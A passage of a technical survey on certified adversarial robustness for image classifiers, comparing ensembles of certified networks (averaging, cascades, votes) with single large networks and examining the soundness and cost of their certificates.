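# Certified robustness from several small networks or one large network

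## Certified robustness, ensembles and what a fair comparison requires

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to score each of several classes, then picks the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images, but for most trained networks, someone can change the answer by deliberately altering an image too slightly for a person to see. Finding such a change takes little computation. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two independent groups, one around Battista Biggio, which treated it as a security problem, and one around Christian Szegedy, which named the phenomenon.

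A certified classifier comes with a proof, for a given input, that no change below a stated size can alter its answer. Such classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images than uncertified ones do, and the proof fails for many images. Combining several trained models into an ensemble is an old way to reduce error in machine learning. It is much less obvious that this works for certified networks, or that an ensemble does better than one larger network with the same total number of weights.

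### Perturbation sets

Any proof about "small changes" requires first defining which changes the attacker may make. The usual choice is a ball, meaning all inputs whose distance from the original is at most some radius ε. Under the l-infinity norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. Under the l2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker may alter many pixels slightly or a few pixels more. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the common l-infinity radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which are 2 and 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

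Certified results under the l2 and l-infinity norms should be compared separately, because the same radius allows different perturbations under each norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Conversely, a certificate for an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, a little over 2/255.

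### Surviving an attack and having a proof

An attack searches the ball, usually by following gradients, for a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed search shows very little because a better one might succeed. Brau and colleagues describe a decade of defenses that withstood the attacks available at the time but were later broken by stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

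A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network is robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, but this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit or use incomplete ones, which need less computation but may return "unknown".

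Three error rates follow. Clean error is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Attack error is the share that it gets wrong either as they stand or after a particular attack. Verified error is the share for which there is no proof that the classifier stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Here they are on ten invented test images:

| Images | Answer when unmodified | Attack | Proof of a stable answer | Clean error | Attack error | Verified error |
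|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | not needed | found | counts | counts | counts |
| 2, 3 | correct | succeeds | impossible | – | counts | counts |
| 4, 5 | correct | fails | not found | – | – | counts |
| 6 to 10 | correct | fails | found | – | – | – |

Clean error is 1/10, attack error 3/10 and verified error 5/10. Suppose image 4 has a harmful perturbation that the attack missed, and image 5 is safe but the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it. The true worst-case error is then 4/10, between the attack error and the verified error. Image 1 is included because a classifier's prediction can be provably stable but wrong, in which case it still counts as an error.

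Verified error is always at least as high as attack error on the same images, provided that the certificate is sound, meaning that it is never issued when an allowed perturbation could change the answer. Every image counted in the attack error is either misclassified to begin with or has a known perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, so it cannot be proved correct.

The distance between testing and proving can be enormous. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained two networks of the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity radius 2/255. The one trained only against attacks had a clean error of 11.8% and an attack error of 26.7%, but a verified error of 98.8%. The one trained for certification had 18.5%, 29.3% and 35.6%. By any test one could run, the attack-trained network is the better of the two, yet a verifier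 with up to 600 seconds per image could vouch for about one image in eighty. (De Palma ran this verification on the first 500 test images only. That explains an oddity in his results for TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where the certified network's verified error of 67.4% sits just below its attack error of 67.7%. The two figures come from different sets of images.)

### Three routes to a certificate

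One way to certify robustness is to bound the network's outputs. The verifier works out, layer by layer, what range of values each neuron can take over the whole ball of allowed inputs. This gives a guaranteed lower limit on each margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If all these limits are positive, no input in the ball changes the answer. Interval bounds, which keep just a lower and an upper number per neuron, are quick to compute but loose. Linear bounds follow how the output depends on the perturbation and are usually tighter. If a limit is negative, a branch-and-bound verifier can split the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bound each one separately, but the number of cases grows quickly.

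Another method bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If L is small, a small input change cannot alter the scores enough to overturn a clear lead. For the l2 norm, the certified radius is the prediction gap (the highest score minus the second highest) divided by √2 × L. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the prediction cannot change within a radius of about 0.35, and computing this certificate takes a single pass through the network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound on L, but for an ordinary trained network the product is so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

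Randomized smoothing changes how one uses a network without changing its internals. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. The certified radius grows with the share of copies that receive that answer. This works with almost any network, however large, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and holds only with high probability. *LipNeXt* (2026) gives the usual rate of false certificates as below 0.1% and says the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image.

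The choice of method depends a good deal on the norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for l2 perturbations. For l-infinity, most certified training relies on output bounds, although De Palma acknowledges that Lipschitz designs do better on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

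### Training so that certificates succeed

Ideally, a network would train on the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each training image, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training underestimates it by using the loss at the point an attack finds, while certified training overestimates it by using a loss computed from guaranteed bounds. Reducing the overestimate forces the true worst-case loss down too, and also produces a network whose outputs are easy to bound. The best current methods combine the two losses with an adjustable weight. Interval bounds are the loosest but, somewhat surprisingly, work best in training. De Palma attributes this to the smoother loss they produce.

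Certified robustness comes with higher clean error, the share of unmodified photographs a network misclassifies. In De Palma's pair of networks, clean error rose from 11.8% to 18.5% at radius 2/255 and from 21.8% to 44.9% at radius 8/255. An error rate near one half leaves a lot of room for improvement, which is one reason to consider ensembles.

Even a perfect certificate has a narrow scope. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that it bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the current answer is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore receive a certificate for its wrong label. The certificate usually doesn't cover rotations and shifts of the image, which tend to fall outside the certified ball, or backdoors planted during training. A theorem about the network also doesn't protect against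 a bug in the code that computes the certificate. All these limits apply to ensembles too.

### Why ensembles reduce ordinary error, and where the argument stops

Networks trained from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes. We can treat each ensemble member's score at a given input as a part common to all members plus its own random deviation. Averaging M members keeps the common part and, if the deviations are independent, divides their variance by M. Expected squared error is the squared error of the common part plus the variance of the deviation, so the average has a lower expected squared error than a typical member.

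That argument assumes an input chosen without regard to the ensemble's members. An attacker chooses the input after examining the members, so the deviations that matter are no longer independent. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, start from the intuition that an ensemble should be harder to attack because an adversary must fool all the members at once. They also cite a 2017 result by He and colleagues in which attacking one type of ensemble took as little as 6% more distortion than attacking a single model.

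A perturbation can make an ensemble that averages its members' outputs wrong even when most of the members are still right. For example, three members might each prefer the correct class to its only rival by a margin of 0.5. A perturbation that lowers one member's margin by 2 and leaves the others unchanged brings the average to (0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.17, so the ensemble is wrong although two members are right. If the members share a weakness, one perturbation lowers all three margins together, and combining them gains nothing. Any worst-case gain from an ensemble therefore requires members that are weak in different directions and a certificate that can account for those differences.

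### Ways of combining members

An averaging ensemble adds up its members' scores, using weights that sum to one, and returns the class with the highest total. A voting ensemble counts its members' labels, possibly with weights, and the two correct members in the example above would have won the vote. A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer, or the last member's answer if none is certified. An averaging ensemble can also be the base classifier for randomized smoothing, in which case every member scores each noisy copy of the input before the ensemble's answers are counted.

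*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides these methods by how much access to the members the certifier needs. Certifying an average by output bounds requires access to the members' internals, because the certifier treats them as one large network. Votes and cascades need only each member's answer and whether it is certified, so they can combine members certified by quite different methods. This approach requires a proof that sound certificates for the members together give a sound certificate for the ensemble.

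### What "better than one large network" can mean

An ensemble that beats its best member is a weak result, because five members have five times the weights of one, and a single network of that total size might have beaten that member too. A fair comparison gives the ensemble and the single network the same budget, which can be defined in several ways.

A comparison at equal parameters gives the ensemble and the single network the same total number of weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models, does this by comparing K members of N parameters each with a single model of NK parameters. In an ordinary layer, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so four networks have as many weights as one network that is twice as wide. The four have twice as many neurons in total. Exact verification takes more computation as the number of neurons grows,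 so an ensemble and a single network with equal parameters may not take equal effort to certify.

Comparing models at equal inference compute more closely reflects what a user needs to run them. An averaging ensemble runs every member on every input, while a cascade may stop early. The total should also include the compute used for certification, especially under randomized smoothing, where a single network could use the forward passes it saves to classify more noisy copies of the input.

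Matching training compute gives yet another single model to compare against. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) considers S members, each with N parameters and D tokens of training text. Their total training compute is proportional to S × N × D, and a single model that splits the same compute sensibly between parameters and data has √S × N parameters and √S × D tokens. For four members, the single model is twice the size of one member, half what it would be under equal parameters. The rule does not transfer directly to CIFAR-10, where the number of images is fixed and extra compute can only go toward a larger network or longer training, but the available compute still determines the size of the single network.

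At equal parameter counts, theory predicts that an ensemble and a single large model will have nearly the same ordinary error. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studied models in which only the last layer is trained and which have more features than training examples. Averaging M of these models divides the variance by M, and giving one model M times the features reduces its variance by about the same factor. An infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model make identical predictions. Experiments with small neural networks on house prices also showed nearly equal performance. The paper does not consider adversarial attacks, and its exact result requires ensemble members that fit their training data perfectly, which is difficult for networks trained on worst-case bounds. Still, at equal parameter counts, lower variance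 alone is not a reason to expect the ensemble to do better.

Whatever the budget, a fair comparison needs the same training method, verifier and tuning effort on both sides. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, show how much tuning can matter. They tuned several certified training methods on the same seven-layer network, with 300 trials each per benchmark. The older CROWN-IBP method gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over its best published results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and newer methods gained one or two points in both clean and certified accuracy on some benchmarks. If an ensemble beats a published single network by a point or two, the reason may only be that the single network was poorly tuned.

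Kaulen and colleagues also object to comparing single configurations. Every method can trade clean error against verified error, so an ensemble that lowers one and raises the other may only have moved along a curve that the single network is also on. A fair comparison should either show that the ensemble lowers both errors or compare the two methods' whole curves. Choosing settings on the test images, which is common in this field, also makes results look better than they are. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every curve got worse. An ensemble has extra settings to choose, such as the weights and the number of members, so this practice can inflate its results more.

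## Averaging the scores of certified networks

The networks in an averaging ensemble may be weak in different directions, but this helps the ensemble's certificate only if the bounds depend on the direction of the perturbation. Linear bounds do, and Zhang and colleagues used them in a method called RobBoost. It starts from several networks that are already certified, bounds each network's margins by linear functions of the perturbation, and chooses the averaging weights to push the worst-case margins on the training images above zero.

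### The certified margin of one network

Take one image, its correct class and one rival class. The margin between the two scores is a complicated function of the perturbation, because ReLUs switch on and off as the pixels change. A verifier can still find a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the range of values the neuron can take. Then it works backward from the output to the pixels, at each step substituting whichever line keeps the bound valid. For every allowed perturbation Δ of an image x, this gives

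margin(x + Δ) ≥ L·Δ + c

Each entry of the vector L is the sensitivity of the bound to one pixel value. The number c is the bound at the unmodified image, so it can't exceed the true margin there. Both depend on the image, the rival class and ε, so the verifier must recompute them for each combination.

Zhang and colleagues subtract the rival class's final-layer weights from the correct class's, so the verifier bounds the difference between the scores directly. Bounding the two scores separately would be looser, because it would allow for a single perturbation that minimizes the correct class's score and maximizes the rival's, and such a perturbation may be impossible.

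The worst case of a linear function is easy to find. Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker lowers every pixel value with a positive entry in L by ε and raises every one with a negative entry by ε. The bound drops by ε times the sum of the absolute entries. For other norms the same reasoning gives ε times the dual norm of L, which is the largest change that L can produce for a perturbation of size one. (The dual of the l2 norm is the l2 norm itself.) The certified margin is therefore

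M = c − ε‖L‖

where ‖L‖ is the dual norm. If M is positive against all nine rivals in a ten-class problem, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. A negative M proves nothing either way.

### The same formula for an average

The members' scores need a common scale before averaging. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten doesn't change its answers or its robustness, but it makes M ten times larger, so that network would dominate any average. Zhang and colleagues divide each member's scores by that member's mean c over all training images and rival classes. They think other normalizers would also work, as long as the margins end up at a similar magnitude.

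Now give the members weights α₁ to α_T, none of them negative, which sum to one. Adding the members' lower bounds in these proportions gives a valid lower bound for the average, so

M(average) = Σ αₜcₜ − ε‖Σ αₜLₜ‖

The members can have different architectures, since every Lₜ has the same number of entries. The formula adds the sensitivities before it takes the norm, so if one member's score difference rises when a pixel gets brighter and another's falls, the two effects offset each other.

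Here is an example with two pixels, two members and one rival class. Let ε be 0.1 under the l-infinity norm, let c be 0.35 for both members, and let L₁ = (3, 2) and L₂ = (3, −2). Each member has M = 0.35 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.15, so neither is certified. The equal average has L = (3, 0) and M = 0.35 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.05, so it is certified. The table shows the bounds at each member's worst perturbation.

| Perturbation | Bound for member 1 | Bound for member 2 | Bound for the average |
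|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1), worst for member 1 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| (−0.1, +0.1), worst for member 2 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

The attacker can't fully hurt both members, because that would require darkening and brightening the second pixel at the same time. Darkening the first pixel does hurt both, whatever their weights. The certificate holds as long as member 1's share of the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

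Whether sensitivities cancel like this in real networks has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues plotted L for two networks trained on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training. For an image of a "1", the ordinary network's sensitivities were scattered over the empty background, while the adversarially trained network's lay almost entirely on the digit. Zhang and colleagues hoped that averaging would cancel the scattered sensitivities. But members with good robustness training have less scattered sensitivity to cancel, and if they all depend on the same strokes of the digit, their sensitivities there will mostly add up, as the first pixel's do in the example.

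### What the members' certificates imply for the average

By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. For the weighted sensitivities this means ‖Σ αₜLₜ‖ ≤ Σ αₜ‖Lₜ‖. Substituting it into the formula for the average gives

M(average) ≥ Σ αₜcₜ − ε Σ αₜ‖Lₜ‖ = Σ αₜMₜ

The average's certified margin is at least the weighted average of the members' certified margins, so an image that every member certifies stays certified under any weights. The average can still do worse than its best member, because a member with a badly negative margin can pull the average down.

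Zhang and colleagues used both ends of this range to shrink their weight search. They removed the training cases in which every member's margin is positive, which is safe because the average's margin is then positive under any weights. They also removed the cases in which every member's margin is negative, reasoning that an ensemble cannot improve robustness there. The two-pixel example contradicts this, because both members fail but their average succeeds. A safe rule would remove only the cases in which every member's c is zero or below, because M(average) is at most Σ αₜcₜ and so can't be positive in those cases.

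This doesn't make any RobBoost certificate unsound, but it means the search ignored some cases that might have been certified with good weights, and those are the cases where cancellation would matter most. They made up 2.84% of the total on MNIST at ε = 0.3 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), 3.97% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 14.11% at 8/255. The paper calls these cases examples, but they must be pairs of an image and a rival class. At 8/255 it lists 56.23% of examples as robust for all models. If those were images, the inequality would guarantee that the equal-weight average certified at least 56.23% of the training images, but it certified only about 25%. Zhang and colleagues did not try keeping the discarded pairs, so we don't know how much the shortcut weakened their results.

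### Interval bounds lose the cancellation

The average behaves differently with interval bounds, which the best current training methods rely on. Kaulen and colleagues describe the calculation using a box with a center c and a half-width for each neuron. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b moves the center to Wc + b and multiplies the half-widths by |W|, the matrix of absolute values. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to the lower and upper ends separately.

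An averaging ensemble is a single network whose members run side by side and meet in one last linear layer. The members share no neurons before that layer, so each one's box is the same as if it ran alone. The last layer contains only the weights αₜ, which are never negative, so taking absolute values changes nothing. The average's center is the weighted average of the members' centers, its half-width is the weighted average of their half-widths, and its lower end is therefore the weighted average of their lower ends:

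M(average, by intervals) = Σ αₜMₜ

The average can exceed this minimum with linear bounds but not with interval bounds. Suppose the two linear functions in the example are the members' exact margins. Each member's interval runs from −0.15 to 0.85, and so does the average's, although the average's true range is 0.05 to 0.65. An interval doesn't record which pixel change produced its lower end, so the verifier can't account for the fact that the two lower ends need opposite changes.

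An interval-certified average can still certify an image that every member fails to certify, because the members may fail against different rivals. Suppose member 1 has a certified margin of −0.1 against "cat" and +0.5 against "dog", and member 2 has the reverse. Neither can certify the image, but their equal average has a certified margin of +0.2 against both rivals. With intervals, averaging cannot certify an image against a particular rival if every member fails against that rival. The discarding rule that Zhang and colleagues used would have been correct for such pairs of image and rival.

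A network can be trained with one bound and verified with another. Many verifiers compute intervals for the neurons inside the network and then carry linear bounds from the output back to the pixels. This preserves cancellation because the final bound again has an L. Using intervals throughout makes the bound somewhat looser even for a single network, and in an ensemble it also loses the cancellation, which is one of the main reasons to build an ensemble.

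### Choosing the weights

RobBoost picks the weights by minimizing a hinge loss, the sum of max(1 − M, 0) over all remaining pairs of training image and rival class. A pair without a certificate adds at least 1, so the loss is an upper limit on the number of failed pairs. The verified error, however, counts images with at least one failed pair. An image with nine failed pairs adds no more to the verified error than an image with one, but it can dominate the loss.

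The loss is convex in the weights and consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Zhang and colleagues minimize it by coordinate descent, which adjusts one member's weight at a time:

1. Pick a member at random and treat its weight as the unknown, scaling all the other weights by a common factor so that the total stays at one.
2. Find the kinks. Each pixel's combined sensitivity is now a linear function of the unknown weight, and its absolute value has a kink where the sensitivity passes through zero. The hinge adds further kinks where M reaches 1.
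3. Sort the kinks and move through them from 0 to 1, updating the slope of the loss at each one. The lowest value must lie at a kink or at one of the two ends.
4. Set the weight to that value and pick another member.

In the two-pixel example, the only kink between 0 and 1 is at one half, the best weight, where the sensitivity to the second pixel is zero. The full MNIST training set, with 60,000 images, nine rivals per image and 784 pixels, gives over 400 million possible kinks for every weight update, so it is useful to discard pairs beforehand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that coordinate descent can stop at a kink that isn't the true minimum, but they found two or three rounds over all the members sufficient.

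### Results against equal weights

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a certified training method based on linear bounds to train small convolutional networks of various shapes, 12 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. A twelfth, larger CIFAR-10 network ran out of memory. The CIFAR-10 members ranged from about 0.1 to 3 MB. RobBoost set its weights using the training images, and the baseline was the equal-weight average of all members. Both columns below show errors on the test images.

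| Data and ε | Verified error, equal weights | Verified error, RobBoost | Gain in points | Size after RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.56% | 4.47% | 0.09 | 5.3 of 9.1 MB |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 13.66% | 12.58% | 1.08 | 7.4 of 9.1 MB |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 38.60% | 36.61% | 1.99 | 5.7 of 9.1 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.68% | 49.51% | 2.17 | 6.1 of 10.0 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.50% | 74.27% | 0.23 | 5.6 of 10.0 MB |

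RobBoost had lower verified error in all five settings, though at 8/255 the difference was 23 images in 10,000. It also shrank the ensembles by 19% to 44%, because it gave some members zero weight.

Clean error also fell or stayed level. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it fell from 38.28% to 34.77%, a larger drop than the one in verified error. These figures apparently come from a sample of 256 test images, since every clean error and attack error in this comparison is a multiple of 1/256. If so, the number of mistakes fell from 98 to 89, and these counts are far too small to give a good estimate of the true improvement.

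A larger problem is the baseline. Equal weights give a 0.1 MB network as much influence as one thirty times its size, so a method could beat them by leaving out the weakest members, without any cancellation. Comparing RobBoost with the best single member would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the members' individual errors here. The first network in their sequential CIFAR-10 run at 2/255, described below, had a verified error of 51.18% alone, slightly lower than the 51.68% of the equal-weight average of eleven networks. If that network is typical of the better members, equal weights were no improvement on a single small network, and RobBoost's gain over one was around 1.7 points.

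They also compared the ensembles with one published 40 MB ResNet. Its verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was higher, at 78.22%, but it differs from the ensembles in more than size.

### Five members of the same design

Zhang and colleagues do report the members' own errors in a smaller experiment. They trained five networks of one architecture, each on a different random 80% of the pixels. The idea comes from random forests, where giving each tree only part of the input makes the trees differ.

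| Verified error | Five members | Equal weights | RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 42.98%, 45.30%, 51.62%, 45.13%, 49.32% | 43.94% | 42.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.00%, 55.11%, 54.97%, 54.73%, 55.07% | 53.61% | 53.61% |

On MNIST, the equal-weight average did worse than the best member. RobBoost beat that member by 0.14 points, or 14 test images, with five times as many weights. The members differ by more than 8 points, partly because they use different pixel subsets and probably also because of chance in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies how strongly certified robustness varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Given this variation, a 0.14-point difference from one set of five networks is no evidence of a gain over the best member.

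The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing. The five members' verified errors are within 0.4 points of one another, and averaging their scores gives a verified error 1.1 points lower than the best member's. Clean error also fell, from 41.77% for the best member to 40.79% with equal weights. Optimizing the weights did not improve verified error further, as one would expect when the members are nearly equal in quality. So this small gain comes from averaging itself.

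### Training the members in sequence

The version of RobBoost described so far can only use cancellation that already exists between finished networks. In a second version, modeled on gradient boosting, Zhang and colleagues train the members one after another. While a new member trains, the earlier ones stay frozen, so their Lₜ and cₜ are constants. The training loss depends on the certified margin of the whole sum, including the new member. If the earlier members are too sensitive to brightening some pixel, the new member can lower the loss by learning the opposite sensitivity.

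With five members trained this way, verified error on MNIST at 0.3 fell from 39.8% for the first member to 34.6% for all five. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it fell from 51.18% to 49.55%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first two or three members.

The MNIST figure is 2 points better than RobBoost achieved with twelve independently trained members, and it is the paper's strongest evidence that members can learn to compensate for one another. On CIFAR-10, however, the sequential ensemble did not beat the independent one (49.55% against 49.51%), although the paper describes sequential training as better overall. Neither run included a control that gave the first network the extra training time or the extra weights, so a single network might be able to achieve some of the 5.2-point gain on MNIST.

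### Averaging Lipschitz networks

An average of Lipschitz networks can also be certified deterministically. If each member's output changes by no more than its input does, the same is true of any weighted average of the members. Certifying the average then requires only the gap between its top two scores on the unmodified image, which takes one forward pass per member to compute.

Lipschitz bounds take little compute, but they have the same drawback as interval bounds. A Lipschitz constant limits how far a score can move but not in which direction, so the certified margin against each rival class is just the weighted average of the members' margins. Any gain has to come from averaging out random variation between training runs.

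Li, Xin and Zhang (2021) analyze this effect in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*. As the number of members grows, the margin of the averaged scores on each training image approaches the mean margin over all possible training runs, so images with a large enough mean margin keep their certificates. But their theorem is too weak to explain results with realistic numbers of members. For ten members, 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, it allows the margin of the averaged scores to fall about 0.83 below the mean, where the largest possible margin is 1. It also assumes that every member classifies every training image correctly.

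Li and colleagues averaged ten small networks of about 0.7 million weights each. Certified accuracy rose from 75.82% to 78.75% on MNIST at 0.3, from 67.39% to 73.43% on Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) at 0.1, and from 29.54% to 33.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When they averaged five networks of roughly 84 million weights each, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 93.14% to 92.77% on MNIST and from 79.01% to 78.47% on Fashion-MNIST.

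The CIFAR-10 ensemble has a certified accuracy of 33.42% but an accuracy under attack of only 31.38%, which is impossible on the same images if the certificate is sound. The single MNIST network's certified accuracy also exceeds its accuracy under attack, by half a point. Either the attack and certified figures come from different images, or one of the calculations contains an error. If the attack figure is correct, the true gain on CIFAR-10 is at most 1.8 points, not 3.9.

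### What it costs to verify an average

With linear bounds, computation grows in proportion to the number of members, because the verifier bounds each one separately and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues found that computing the bounds for all training images took about as long as one pass of certified training, which needs 100 to 200 passes. Computing both the bounds and the weights took one to two hours, while training each member took hours to days.

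Existing software can also verify the ensemble as a whole. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, merged the members into one large network with a final averaging layer and passed it to an unmodified single-network verifier based on linear relaxations. This worked for an ensemble of ten five-layer MNIST networks after they rewrote the convolutions as ordinary linear layers.

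Exact verification by branch and bound is much harder. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a version that splits the input region into smaller boxes and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. Images have too many pixels for this, so verifiers split on ReLUs instead. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2019) used this approach on convolutional networks that earlier methods could not handle. If each of k members has n ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided, certifying the members one by one involves at most k × 2ⁿ cases. Certifying their average involves up to 2ᵏⁿ, because each combination of ReLU states across all members is a separate case. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases early, but the number left can still grow exponentially with the number of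 members.

The measured running times fit this. Jonas and Evans tried an exact solver on the average of two very shallow MNIST networks, with a limit of 240 seconds per image. The solver certified more of the 100 test images for the average than for either member at every perturbation size, but it sometimes reached the time limit, and they abandoned it for deeper networks. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) used five MNIST networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons each, about as small as a useful digit classifier can be. For the five-member average, 35% of the queries were unfinished after 24 hours. When they checked only whether one perturbation could fool two given members at once, most queries took a few seconds and about 1% timed out.

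These experiments somewhat overstate the difficulty today, because the verifiers were older and the members had no certified training, which would have tightened their bounds. The current leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes its linear bounds on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that it won again. But its developers reserve exact integer programming for smaller networks, and the competition's limit of six hours per benchmark allows only 3.6 minutes for each of 100 images.

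Verifying even a single network this way takes a long time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 and 1,585 hours verifying the best networks from two training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged, which led them to argue for networks that are quick to verify.

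At equal parameter counts, an ensemble takes less work to bound than one large network, but its worst case in an exact search is larger. A verifier that bounds every neuron by working back to the input does work proportional to the number of neurons times the number of weights beneath them. In the earlier example of four members and one network twice as wide, each member's neurons depend only on that member's weights, so bounding all four takes about half the work of bounding the wide network. But the ensemble has twice as many ReLUs for an exact search to split, which makes its worst case far larger. A comparison that gives both sides the same exact verifier and time limit may therefore penalize the ensemble for unfinished proofs, even where it is just as robust.

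### Work since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a deterministic certificate for an averaging ensemble against input perturbations in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest recent work, *CEAR* (2026) certifies ensembles by randomized smoothing, so its guarantee is probabilistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives deterministic certificates for ensembles, but against an attacker who flips training labels. It also found that using information from inside the members certified substantially more than treating them as black boxes. Similarly, linear bounds can certify an average even when every member fails certification.

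RobBoost's results therefore come from networks and training methods from 2019. Single certified networks have since improved at small radii such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, although Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress at 8/255. No one has shown whether averaging several of today's networks would still gain a point or two. Meanwhile, work on deterministic certification has moved toward larger networks, and *LipNeXt* scales single Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion weights.

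## Combining certified answers by cascade or by vote

Cascades and votes use only each member's label and whether that label is certified at radius ε, not the bounds on scores that an average needs. Certifying the ensemble therefore takes little more work than certifying its members. A strict rule makes such certification sound for votes, but the obvious certificate for cascades turned out to be false.

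### The original cascade

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the cascade in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* because certified training left much of each network unused. The training loss penalized sensitivity to the input so heavily that many filters shrank to zero, even in large networks. So they trained several networks in turn, the first on all the images and each later one only on those that no earlier network could certify.

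At test time, the cascade returns the label from the first network whose prediction is certified. If no prediction is certified, the original algorithm returns no answer, while the version that Mangal and colleagues analyze returns the last network's label.

The reported gains were large. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a cascade of residual networks had a verified error of 36.41%, against 46.11% for a single residual network. Clean error rose from 31.72% to 35.93%, which is expected when later networks overrule uncertified answers that were often right. A cascade of small networks reached a verified error of 39.35%. Its published version has five members with about 1.1 million weights in total, so it seemed to do far better than a single residual network with four times as many weights. If the certificate had been sound, this result would have clearly favored several small networks over one large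 one.

### Why the certificate is unsound

Suppose the input is a single number and ε is 1. Member 1 answers "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it, so it can certify "cat" only below −0.5. Member 2 answers "dog" everywhere and can always certify it.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat, no certificate | dog, certified | dog, certified |
| −0.6 | cat, certified | dog, certified | cat, certified |

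The two inputs are only 0.6 apart, yet the cascade certifies a different label at each, so both of its certificates are false. The members' own certificates are all correct, but each covers only that member's label, and a small perturbation can change which member's label the cascade returns.

Mangal and colleagues prove the general result with the same kind of counterexample. At x, the first member has no certificate and the second certifies y. At a nearby x′, the first member certifies a different label, which the cascade returns. This can happen even when both members are sound.

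The flaw also makes the reported accuracy easy to inflate. A network that labels every image a cat never changes its answer, so it is certified everywhere. Adding it as the last member would raise the cascade's apparent certified accuracy by the share of cats among the leftover images.

### Attacks on the published cascades

To find out how much this matters in practice, Mangal and colleagues designed an attack and ran it on the networks that Wong's group had released. If the cascade answers y at x, the attack picks a member that gives x a different label and searches for a nearby input x′ at which that member has a certificate and all earlier ones have none. It can also target the last member, which only needs to give a wrong label, because the cascade uses that member's answer when no member has a certificate. The attack can ignore any other member that answers y at x, because a certificate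 for another label at x′ would also cover x, where the member answers y.

The table lists the best member's certified accuracy, the cascade's apparent certified accuracy, and the cascade's accuracy under attack. "Exact" marks networks trained with bounds that were computed exactly rather than estimated.

| Data, norm and ε | Networks | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
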